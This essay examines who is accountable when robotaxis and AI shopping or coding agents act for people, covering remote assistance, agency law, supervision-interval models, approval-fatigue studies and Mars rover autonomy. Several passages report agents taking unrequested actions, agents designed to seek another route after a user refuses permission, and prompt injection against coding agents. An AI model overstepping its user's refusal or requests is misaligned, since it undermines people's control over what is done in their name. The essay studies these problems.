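# Robots under occasional human command and shopping bots: who is accountable when a machine acts for a person

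## What it means to delegate a task to a machine

A person delegates a task to a machine by setting a goal and letting the machine choose the steps. The person gives input only occasionally, such as a daily list of orders, an answer to a question, or approval before a payment. Two machines that drew official attention in the United States in 2026 work this way.

In January a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but the worker answered no, and the car drove past. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

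The other machine is the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet web browser. A user tells it what to buy on Amazon, and it works through the shop's pages from the user's own account. Amazon sued Perplexity. In August a federal appeals court concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers in the sense of US anti-hacking law, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon has since asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026).

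With both the taxi and the browser, someone chose the goal (a destination or a purchase), the machine worked out how to reach it, and a person stepped in again only at certain moments. *Delegated autonomy* is the freedom a machine has to choose its own actions, within its task, until the next human input. The *supervision interval* is the time or number of actions between one human check or command and the next. The *principal* is the person or organisation for whom the machine acts, and the *provider* is the company that builds or runs it. With the Assistant, the shopper is the principal and Perplexity is the provider. With a robotaxi, Waymo is the provider, and it may also be the principal when the car is driving around with no booking.

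### What "autonomy" covers

People use the word for at least three things, and arguments about machines slide easily from one to another.

The simplest measure of delegation is how long the machine runs without human input. *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design* (Heckman and Wobbrock, 1999), an early survey of the law on software agents, describes programs of this kind, which take on a task and continue without constant feedback from the user. How long a machine runs unsupervised is separate from how much discretion it has. A thermostat runs for months untouched, but it can only switch the heating on or off. A car with remote-control parking has more to decide because it must manoeuvre itself into a space, but the driver supervises it constantly, standing within about six metres and holding a phone, and the car stops the moment the driver lets go.

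Duration should be the easiest to measure, but companies don't always disclose it. A Mars rover gets its orders about once a day. Nobody outside the robotaxi companies knows how often their remote workers step in. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that his staff asked seven companies for this figure and all seven declined to give it.

Autonomy can also mean setting one's own goals. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, treated systems that generate their own purposes as a future possibility, and rovers, robotaxis and shopping bots hardly have this kind of autonomy. A shopping agent told to find a cheap kettle may open a price-comparison site first, which in a weak sense is a goal it set for itself, but the step serves the user's goal of finding a kettle. With robotaxis, even a change of plan can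 come from a person, since the vocabulary of BSI (2023), the British standards body, allows for a remote worker to give an automated driving system revised goals mid-journey.

Shifting between meanings of "autonomy" matters because moral philosophy associates the word with free will and intention. When engineers call a drone autonomous, meaning only that it can take off from and land on an aircraft carrier unaided, a reader may conclude without justification that the drone can bear responsibility or that its operators bear less.

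### Driving, assisting and leaving alone

A fairly careful vocabulary now exists for the kinds of human input to road vehicles. The Law Commission, which advises the UK government on reforming the law of England and Wales, developed much of it in *Remote Driving* (2023).

*Remote driving* is direct control of a vehicle's motion by a person who is not in or beside it. For example, Tesla told the senator's office that its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. It takes little to count as a driver. Under the Commission's test, a driver is anyone who steers, accelerates, brakes or releases a brake, or who watches the road ready to intervene at once. BSI adopted nearly the same wording two months later. Anyone who does even one of these things takes on all of a driver's duties. The Law Commission's full advice (2023) cites an English case in which a drunk man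 sat in a car with the steering locked and no key in the ignition, released the parking brake and rolled 30 feet. The court convicted him of driving under the influence. The Commission defends this strictness by arguing that, under a looser test, software would do part of the driving and a person would do the rest, but nobody would legally be the driver.

*Remote assistance* is information or advice that a distant person gives to a machine that still controls itself. In the Commission's example, a vehicle stops in front of an object it cannot identify. A *remote assistant* looks at the picture, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle then finds its own path.

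In *unassisted operation*, the machine operates without any human help. For example, several robotaxi companies say that a car that loses contact with its remote staff will bring itself to a safe state, typically by pulling over.

The Commission calls the line between driving and assisting a question of fact and degree. If a remote worker orders a car to stop, and the car changes lane by itself and pulls in at the next opportunity, the worker has assisted. If the car simply brakes where it is, the Commission sees no difference from pressing the pedal, so the worker has driven. The distinction matters because a driver is exposed to far more criminal liability than an assistant. It depends on who works the controls, not on whose judgement settled the matter. In Austin, the worker touched neither the brake nor the steering wheel and so only assisted under these definitions, even though the worker's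 answer seems to have decided whether the car moved.

Shopping software has rough counterparts. A user who takes over the mouse is doing something like remote driving, and one who tells the program which of two kettles looks better is assisting it. A program that can't pay without the user's consent is working under *prior approval*, which means the machine must get a yes or no from a person before a particular action.

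### Who explains, who deserves blame, who pays

Accountability, moral responsibility and liability often fall on the same person, so people use the words interchangeably. A hypothetical mishap shows how they differ.

A remote driver in an English control centre is bringing an empty hire car to a customer when the mobile connection drops on a left-hand bend. The car has only the most basic protection against this. It brakes, but for several metres it keeps going the way it was pointing, crosses the centre line and hits an oncoming cyclist. (The failure itself, minus the cyclist, is the Law Commission's own illustration of why simple braking might be acceptable only in places like straight roads at very low speeds.)

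*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or to suffer a penalty, and it can exist without moral fault. In *Law Commission says that robust regulation needed*, the technology-law society SCL explains that under the Commission's recommended rules, an insurer would compensate the cyclist automatically, and the remote driver would not be liable for a fault beyond their control, such as a lost connection. The insurer would pay because that is its role, even though it had done nothing wrong.

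*Accountability* means having to explain what happened and bear consequences for it. Here it falls on the company that runs the control centre. The Commission wants any such company to submit a safety case before its vehicles go on the road, covering, among other things, what the vehicle does when communication fails. A regulator would presumably want to know what the company had written there about bends.

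*Moral responsibility* concerns who deserves blame. If a manager knew that the route had bends and bought the cheap braking system anyway, the manager is to blame, even if never named in court. The remote driver, whom most newspaper readers would think of first, may owe no money and deserve no blame.

None of this is specific to machines. Asaro gives the example of a delivery driver who hits a parked car on the usual round. The employer pays, even though the employer was not there, but would not pay if the driver had taken the truck to visit a friend. Product law can go further and make a manufacturer liable when nobody was careless. The reason, according to Heckman and Wobbrock, is that producers can absorb or insure against a loss more easily than an injured customer can, and are better placed to prevent the next one. They also note that, when they wrote, most US states limited this no-fault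 liability to physical harm, not purely financial loss. A robot that breaks someone's leg and a program that wastes someone's $400 could therefore fall under different liability rules, even if the same sort of error caused both.

### Two meanings of "agent"

Economists call anyone who acts for somebody else an agent, and the person they act for a principal. They worry that the agent may want something different from what the principal wants, and that the agent usually knows things the principal does not. Suppose a homeowner hires an estate agent on commission. Waiting another month for a better offer would earn the estate agent very little, so it suits the estate agent to recommend accepting the current one, and the owner has no good way to tell whether that advice is honest. Serious problems arise only when both conditions hold. If the estate agent wanted exactly what the owner wants, the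 owner's ignorance would do little harm, and if the owner could see everything, a contract could simply reward good work.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article, applies this analysis to software and identifies problems of unequal information, discretion and loyalty. The point about information carries over fairly easily, since a user rarely sees why a program chose one seller over another. The point about conflicting interests needs more care, because a program draws no commission. When interests diverge, the conflict is usually with the provider's interests, or else the program pursues a different goal from the one the user meant.

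Lawyers use the word "agent" more narrowly, for a person with authority to bind another person, the principal, to what the agent signs. The standard American summary of agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, and Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* gives the main tests. An agent has *actual authority* when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. *Apparent authority* depends instead on what the outsider believes. If a company lets a supplier go on thinking that the office manager handles purchases, it may have to pay for the chairs she orders even if her boss had privately told her to stop. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) lists loyalty to the principal among the agent's duties, and says the principal must cover costs that the agent runs up while acting within authority. The same article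 stresses that agency law concerns three parties, because the outsider's position matters as much as those of the agent and the principal.

Calling software an agent does not make it one in this legal sense. The relationship requires a person on each side, and the law does not count a program as a person. A program cannot agree to serve, owe loyalty, collect an indemnity or lose a lawsuit. The Restatement therefore treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. Heckman and Wobbrock reported in 1999 that defences such as "my agent did it" had not succeeded. The appeals court in the Amazon case likewise read "whoever" in the anti-hacking statute to mean a person, not a software tool.

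Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) presents a case imagined by researchers from computer science, law and related fields, in which a household agent that has adapted to its owner for years slanders the owner's coworker online. The researchers did not rule out that the law might one day treat such an agent as a legal entity, as it treats corporations. Asaro doubts that legal personhood would solve much at present. Even if the law adopted it later, he finds it unclear whether each running copy of a program would be a separate legal subject or all the copies together would be one, and how anyone would punish either.

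Calling software a tool doesn't settle whose tool it is. In a passage that the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World quotes in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the court wrote that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs both direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers. A fax machine, by contrast, doesn't need continual instructions from its manufacturer.

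### Responsibility as something people arrange

A common worry is that as machines grow more independent, they will cause more and more harms for which nobody is responsible. Philosophers call such a case a *responsibility gap*. The worry rests on the claims that machines that learn will behave in ways even their makers cannot foresee, and that it is unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control.

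Deborah Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, and Merel Noorman rejected the idea that complex technology itself creates a gap in responsibility in their 2014 paper *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, which the magazine Technology and Society put online in 2017. They do not deny that some machines will be hard to predict. But they argue that any gap would come from people's decisions to release a machine without knowing how it will behave and without assigning anyone to answer for it.

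The argument rests on a view of responsibility as a set of practices, meaning a group's settled ways of working out who owes what to whom and what follows when someone fails. Some are written down, in military codes or job descriptions, and others are just what colleagues expect of one another. Under such practices, people routinely answer for things they did not control moment by moment. According to an earlier paper by Mamdani and Pitt, which Johnson and Noorman quote, the owner of an artificial agent need not approve its every action but takes responsibility for all its possible behaviour while it acts in the owner's place. On that view, a longer supervision interval does not reduce the owner's responsibility.

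They also want people to consider everyone who makes the machine work, not just the machine. For example, a robot may find its own way around a hospital to deliver telemedicine. The design team had to make sure it was properly tested, the hospital has to train the staff who run it, and whoever bought it had to check that it fitted the hospital's procedures. If we ignore these people, the robot does seem to act on its own.

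This seems right as a reply to the claim that gaps are inevitable. Asaro, who is more pessimistic about the law's readiness, concedes a version of it, saying that unpredictability alone need not defeat liability if those who introduce it can be made to answer for it. The argument helps much less in deciding *which* people should answer. A company that chose to release a machine is responsible for releasing it, but may not deserve blame for a particular collision two years later. And if people choose how to assign responsibility, they can also do it badly. The Mamdani and Pitt rule, for example, would make an ordinary buyer answer for everything a shopping agent might do, including things only the provider could have foreseen. Asaro suggests a condition that would rule this out: those who will carry the liability should be able to understand the risk and have some control over the system so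 that they can manage it.

Whether an arrangement meets that condition depends on who did what. The same four questions identify the relevant facts in every case.

- Who set the task? Usually this is the principal, though it is less obvious than it sounds when a provider's servers supply the steps.
- Who could have stopped the act? A person who had no way to intervene in time is a poor candidate for blame, whatever their job title.
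- Who knew what the machine was doing? The worker with the power to say no may have seen one prompt on a screen, while the company that holds the full record was not looking.
- Who bore the loss? It may have been an insurer, a shop or simply the victim, and it need not be anyone whom the other three answers name.

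## How often a person should check, and who has reason to

How often someone checks a machine partly determines whether anyone could have stopped it in time. Checking takes time and attention, so nobody does it constantly. The person who decides how often to check may not be the one who suffers when a mistake goes unnoticed.

### One person and many robots

Roboticists wanted one operator to run several robots at once, so they needed to measure how long a robot can go unwatched. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define *neglect time* as how long a robot can go without its user's attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Their example is a simple robot that travels in whatever compass direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is roughly the time to the next obstacle, so it is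 shorter in a denser wood. A long neglect time isn't always a good sign, because you can lengthen this robot's just by slowing it down.

*Interaction time* is how long one intervention takes. It covers more than working the controls, since the person also has to understand what the robot is doing and what has gone wrong, and Olsen and Goodrich think this mental work usually takes up most of the effort. Together the two times give the *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can run:

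fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each robot runs for 20 minutes between interventions and each intervention takes 30 seconds. The operator can help 40 other robots in the 20 minutes before the first needs help again, so the fan-out is 41. A remotely driven car has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about one. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use a similar equation that replaces neglect time with the time a robot stays active.

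The figure of 41 holds only if the robots never need help at the same time. In practice several may, and *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) distinguishes the average demand on an operator's attention from these simultaneous demands, which create bottlenecks. A standard queueing calculation can estimate the delays if the averages stay at 20 minutes and 30 seconds but both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions. An operator with 41 robots is then busy about 90% of the time, about five robots are standing still at any moment, and a robot waits more than two minutes on average for help. With 20 robots, the average wait is about 23 seconds.

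Delays are worse when one event makes many cars ask for help at once than when requests bunch together by chance. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights across a city and 41 robotaxis all stop for advice, the last one waits 20 minutes. An average ratio of cars to remote workers, such as Waymo's, is therefore a poor guide to how a fleet will cope in its worst hour.

Olsen and Goodrich add that each interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. If this doubles the interaction time to a minute, one operator can handle 21 robots instead of 41.

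### Errors that last until someone looks

Neglect time suits a robot that stops when it is stuck, since a stopped robot usually does limited harm and is easy to notice, but it suits other failures less well. Olsen and Goodrich measure performance in a navigation task by how fast the robot approaches its goal. A taxi driving past a stopped school bus would score very well on that measure because it doesn't account for the danger to children.

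Suppose a warehouse robot occasionally starts putting parcels on the wrong shelves and continues until a person notices. A simple model, with illustrative numbers, shows how often someone should check it.

Let *c* be the cost of one check, *λ* the number of errors that start per hour, and *h* the harm an error does per hour it continues. Checking every *T* hours costs *c/T* per hour. An error is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts *T*/2 hours and does *hT*/2 of harm. Errors therefore do *λhT*/2 of harm per hour.

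Whoever sets the interval may not bear all of this harm. If that person pays for the checks but bears only a share *s* of the harm, the cost they care about is:

cost per hour = c/T + sλhT/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

T = √(2c / (sλh))

Say a check costs $2 of a worker's time, the robot makes an error once in 100 hours (*λ* = 0.01), and each hour of misplaced parcels does $100 of harm. How often the owner chooses to check then depends on how much of that harm the owner bears.

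| Owner's share of the harm | Interval the owner prefers | Owner's cost per hour | Everyone's cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 hours | $1.41 | $2.12 |
| 0.25 | 4 hours | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| 0.01 | 20 hours | $0.20 | $10.10 |

An owner who bears only a quarter of the harm, because most of it falls on customers whose parcels arrive late, checks half as often as one who bears it all. Checking every four hours instead of every two saves this owner 25 cents an hour and costs the customers 75 cents an hour. The owner needn't be careless or malicious to do this.

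The square root also means that when a machine's error rate falls, the harm falls by a smaller proportion. Suppose the manufacturer cuts the error rate to a tenth. An owner who bears all the harm would sensibly lengthen the interval from 2 hours to about 6.3. Because the owner checks less often, the harm would fall from $1.00 an hour to about $0.32, rather than to $0.10. The owner is still better off overall, but you can't predict how much harm a machine will do from its error rate alone.

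The formula spaces checks evenly, which isn't always best. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) models a person reviewing work that an AI keeps adding to. When reviewing takes almost no effort, the best schedule is nearly even. When later reviews take more effort because there is more to read, the checks should come earlier and closer together, and if the effort rises fast enough, they should all come at the very start.

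When software carries out a task in steps, much of the harm from an error is the work that somebody has to redo. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise AI agents. When the final result was wrong, the participants typically looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. Their model, based on this pattern, compares the time each check takes with the time the user would spend searching and redoing if an error went unnoticed. Under this model, the agent can run longer between checks where its steps are reliable. In one five-step example, the user should check after the third step and then let the last two run together.

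In a test with 48 participants, 81% preferred checks at the points the model selected to a single check at the end, and participants finished 13.54% sooner with those checks. The agents were simulations with planted errors, and the model assumes that every result is clearly right or wrong. Two of the original eight participants had trouble making that judgment when booking hotels, where an agent might pick a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. The model also counts only the user's time, so it ignores any time a step wastes for a seller.

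Both this model and the warehouse formula assume that a check finds every error. If each check of the warehouse robot finds a given error only half the time, errors last three times as long on average, and the best interval for an owner who bears all the harm drops from two hours to about 70 minutes. By this calculation, an inattentive person should check more often, but only if frequent checking doesn't make them even less attentive.

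### Acts that nobody can undo

A check two hours after a machine has bought a non-refundable concert ticket comes too late, so the person has to approve the purchase beforehand.

Suppose a purchase has a chance *p* of being wrong, the buyer has a chance *q* of noticing the mistake when asked to approve it, and the loss is *L* if the mistake goes through. Asking for approval prevents an average loss of *p* × *q* × *L*, so it is worthwhile if the approval costs less than that. For example, a $60 ticket might have a 2% chance of being for the wrong date, and approving it might take a minute of the buyer's time, worth 50 cents. Asking saves an average of 96 cents if the buyer would catch the mistake 80% of the time, but only 48 cents, less than the approval costs, if the buyer would catch it 40% of the time. The break-even point is about 42%.

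In practice, approvals can give a person even less control than this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, notes that AI agents are designed to look for another way to complete a task after a user refuses permission. A user who rejects one ticket seller may have meant that the agent shouldn't buy a ticket at all, but the agent tries the next seller.

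Under the formula, it is better to ask rarely and about the right things, since *q* probably falls as the number of questions rises. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating human attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects people other than the one who delegated it. It also warns that reducing supervision shifts the work of checking rather than removing it. People must still decide beforehand which actions need approval and repair the damage afterwards.

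*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, offers a rough figure for how often an agent would need approval if it had to ask only before irreversible actions. An AI model reviewed nearly a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's interface for developers, and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would ask about once in 125 actions. But the model judged each action separately, and some of the actions were probably tests. Nearly half came from software engineering, where it is usually easy to restore an earlier version of a file. The proportion could be much higher for an agent that mainly buys things.

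### What people approve

The worry that people supervise reliable machines poorly long predates AI agents. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. The designer gives the routine work to the machine and leaves the person to watch for rare faults, which people do badly. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020), Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 as showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Taking over is also hard, because an operator who hasn't been following the process needs time to work out its current state.

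*Automation complacency* is the usual name for watching a machine less closely because it is nearly always right. In the warehouse model, watching a reliable machine less is sensible, so the habit is not simply laziness. It becomes a problem when people still appear to check but no longer look carefully, because the owner then pays *c* for each check and gets almost nothing for it.

The best recent data on how often people check a machine's work come from AI agents that write software, because these have many users and record every click. In February 2026 Anthropic reported how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent, which at the time asked by default for approval of each action. Newer users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about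 9% of its turns (stretches of work between one human input and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though the company acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. This style of supervision is unusually easy in programming, where a person can run the code and see whether it works, but it wouldn't help someone whose agent has already paid for the kettle.

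These turns are also supervision intervals. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because most turns were so short, an average would hide the long ones, in which an unnoticed error had the most time to spread.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a direct measurement of *q*. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but nearly all the commands were presumably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove that the users were careless. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers refused early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

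With *q* at 13.6%, asking the buyer of the $60 ticket would save only about 16 cents, and with *q* at 5%, only 6 cents. Almost any interruption costs more than that. Ticket buyers may well do better than these testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison accepts that constant requests wear people down and that the automatic check is an improvement. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attackers who hide instructions in what the agent reads, and he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

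People did considerably better in a study closer to shopping. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and an airport trip. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, but 11 of 34 approved an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass. At that approval rate, if an assistant added an unwanted pass 2% of the time, each approval request would save the user about 34 cents on average.

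Differences between the two studies can explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's participants saw a plain description of each action and made only 18 decisions in about 11 minutes, with no coding in between. The studies also measured different things. Most people would regret approving a dangerous command, but 30 of the 34 let Yan's assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, and some of them may simply have liked the idea.

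Letting people set rules in advance, such as "never spend money without asking", made things worse in Yan's study. Participants who wrote their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than those who approved every action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off nearly all the decisions, and when asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Yet they felt about as much in control as the other participants. The study was small, involved no real money, and can't show why the rule-writers said yes so often. Still, it suggests that a provider could make users feel in control without making them much safer.

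Part of the problem is that people can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle computer files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. For instance, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

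According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic both describe approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately. If a provider designs an approval step knowing that most users will click through it, a "yes" is poor evidence that the user made a decision, which weakens the argument that clicking it makes the user responsible for what followed.

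### Liability and the reason to check

In the warehouse model, the share *s* can come from many sources, including the law, reputation and conscience. Of these, the law is the easiest for a government to change. Steven Shavell (2007), in *Liability for Accidents*, surveys the economic theory of how liability affects both how much care people take, such as how fast they drive, and whether they take up an activity at all, such as driving. If the warehouse owner had to compensate customers in full for every late parcel, *s* would be 1, and the owner would check every two hours out of self-interest.

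That works only if the owner can pay. Economists call someone whose assets are too small to cover the harm they may cause *judgment-proof*, and Shavell's textbook, *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2024), treats this as a separate problem. Suppose a delivery company has $50,000 in assets and its robot could cause $200,000 worth of injury. A court can hold the company liable for the whole amount, but the company can lose only a quarter of that, so *s* is effectively 0.25. By the warehouse arithmetic, it checks every four hours instead of every two. Compulsory insurance would compensate the victim, but it would restore the incentive to check only if the insurer could see how often the company checks and set the premium accordingly.

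When two parties can each reduce a risk, it is harder to give both enough reason to take care. *Bilateral Accidents with Intrinsically Interdependent Costs of Precaution* (Dharmapala and Hoffmann, 2002) describes the standard model, in which the injurer's care and the victim's care both affect the expected loss. The model fits a shopping agent fairly well, since the provider can make errors rarer and approval requests clearer, while the user can read the requests and check the orders. Ideally, each would act as if they bore the whole loss. But every dollar the provider pays in compensation reduces the user's loss by a dollar, so they can't both bear all of it. If the provider refunds every mistaken purchase, the user has no financial reason to read requests or check orders. If the user bears every loss, the provider has little reason to improve the software, unless customers leave.

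According to Dari Mattiacci and Parisi's *The Economics of Tort Law*, liability for accidents by its nature cannot give perfect incentives to everyone involved, so lawmakers have to choose among second-best rules.

A negligence rule avoids part of the difficulty by making the provider pay only if it was careless. The provider takes care to avoid paying, and users have reason to take care too, because they expect no compensation from a careful provider. But a careful provider pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, however many customers it signs up, so it may expand a service that does more harm than it is worth.

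The provider writes the approval requests, and the user has to answer them. If approving a request shifts the loss to the user, the provider has a reason to ask about everything, and each additional request probably makes the user less likely to read the next one. But a rule that ignored approvals altogether would protect a user who read the request, understood it and agreed anyway. A court could instead ask whether the request gave an ordinary user a realistic chance of catching the error. When software does the checking, as with Anthropic's automatic mode, the case for placing the loss on the provider is stronger, because the provider controls the quality of both the check and the agent.

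A negligence rule also requires a court to know how much checking would have been enough. In the warehouse, checking every two hours instead of every four costs an extra 50 cents an hour and prevents $1.00 of harm, so an owner who checks every four hours is careless. This is easy to judge because the example includes the error rate. To judge a robotaxi company the same way, a court would have to find out how often the cars go wrong and how often the company's remote workers step in. All seven companies refused to give Senator Markey's staff the second figure.

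## Mars rovers: a day's orders at a time

NASA discloses far more about how it supervises its Mars rovers than robotaxi companies do about their cars. Its engineers publish how far each rover has driven, how much of the steering it did itself, and what went wrong.

Nobody can steer a Mars rover in real time, because radio signals take too long to reach it. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) puts the one-way trip at roughly 4 to 24 minutes, depending on the planets' positions in their orbits. The distance given in Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* implies a trip of about 20 minutes in December 2025. Perseverance, the newer of NASA's two working rovers, covers about 93 metres an hour when it steers itself, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026). At that speed, with a 20-minute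 delay each way, the rover would travel about 60 metres between photographing a boulder and receiving an operator's immediate order to stop.

NASA gives the rover a day's work at once because waiting for a new picture after each short move would take too long. On 10 December 2025 Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours. If the operator had waited for a new picture every 10 metres before sending the next order, the waiting alone would have added 16 hours, even with an unbroken radio link. The rover therefore needs a neglect time, the period it can work without human attention, of hours.

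### One day's orders

A Martian day, or *sol*, lasts about 24.6 hours. *The Cyborg Astrobiologist* reports that Spirit and Opportunity, the twin rovers that landed in 2004, received practically all of a sol's commands before they woke up in the morning. Outsiders often imagine instead that operators steer the rovers by sending commands many times a day.

The cycle begins when pictures and status data from the previous sol reach Earth. Engineers check the rover's condition and determine its position. Scientists choose what to examine next, and *rover planners*, the engineers who write the driving and arm commands, work out how to do it. *Distributed Cognition and the Experience of Presence* describes how scientists on the Spirit and Opportunity missions marked their targets in one program, and rover planners used another to turn the requests into specific movements and simulate the results.

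For a drive, the planners sketch a route as *waypoints*, fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. These are usually no more than 100 metres apart. The planners can also mark *keep-out zones* that the rover must not enter, decide how freely it may steer, and limit how steeply it may climb and how much its wheels may slip. For arm movements, the team uses detailed models on Earth to check for collisions, according to *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026).

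Once the team has simulated and reviewed the commands, NASA sends them through the Deep Space Network, its system of large radio antennas. ScienceAlert explains that a Mars orbiter then relays them to the rover.

The rover then works alone until the next contact. On Curiosity and the earlier rovers, if the self-driving software couldn't find a safe path, the rover stopped and the operators found out the following day, according to *Proposing new path-planning metrics for operating rovers on Mars*. NASA calls any unplanned interruption of a driving command a fault, but many faults are routine. In *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025) say they expect every self-driven trip to end in a fault, because the rover keeps driving until its time runs out.

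A needless stop may waste a day, but it rarely harms the rover. The main drawback of this caution is the staff time it requires. Perseverance's robotic operations team has had up to 60 engineers for one rover, whereas Olsen and Goodrich wanted one person to run many robots.

### What moved on board

Sojourner, which landed in 1997, could do little more than react to obstacles as it met them, and it drove 104 metres in its whole mission. Spirit and Opportunity carried the first version of *AutoNav*, software that plans a path around hazards. They used it for only about 5% of their total distance, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*. One reason was that they had to pause and compute before each stretch of a drive, which slowed them down.

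Perseverance uses a newer version of AutoNav. The rover takes pairs of pictures from slightly different positions and uses them to build a three-dimensional map of the ground ahead. AutoNav checks possible paths across the map for rocks, steep slopes and keep-out zones, selects one that leads towards the next waypoint, and repeats the process as the view changes. A second computer processes the pictures in milliseconds, so the rover can plan while it moves. It averages 93 metres an hour this way, compared with 82 when it follows a fixed path sent from Earth.

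Published figures for how much Perseverance drives itself need careful reading. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav "evaluated" 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover covered in its first Mars year (nearly two Earth years). By December 2025 the rover had driven 42.3 kilometres, and its engineers described over 90% of the driving as autonomous. The Tribune's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* reports the project manager's 90% figure as meaning "with no human intervention". Maimone and colleagues also give a lower figure, based on how much freedom the rover had over each part of the distance.

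| Driving mode | What the rover does | Share of distance to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Maps the ground and steers around hazards and keep-out zones | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Maps the ground and stops if there is a hazard in its path | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth and ignores any map it makes | 23.4% |

The engineers' 90% figure includes unguarded drives on which the rover mapped the ground but did not use the map to steer or stop. These drives made up about 15% of the distance covered up to September 2024. Perseverance has chosen its own route for about three-quarters of its distance, while heading for waypoints sent from Earth and avoiding zones that people had marked.

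The planners can stop letting the rover choose its own route when the ground gets difficult. When Perseverance landed, its settings kept AutoNav from climbing slopes steeper than 16 degrees. From March to May 2024, the rover was among steeper slopes and denser rocks where the software could not find an acceptable route, so people planned every turn for two months. The team then ran simulations, raised some limits and changed parts of the software. AutoNav later handled slopes of more than 20 degrees, which no Mars rover had attempted on its own before.

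Other programs make scientific choices. *AEGIS* (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) finds rocks in a rover's pictures and selects targets for its laser instrument. Curiosity pioneered this kind of selection, according to *Towards Camera-LIDAR Fusion-Based Terrain Modelling for Planetary Surfaces*, and Perseverance uses AEGIS too. The program lets a rover start studying a new stop before anyone on Earth has seen it. Another instrument on Perseverance scans rocks with X-rays and adjusts the scan based on what it detects. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) describes this as probably the first time a spacecraft on another planet made decisions by analysing composition. A poor choice by either program wastes some observing time but probably does no other harm, so these decisions are fairly safe to delegate.

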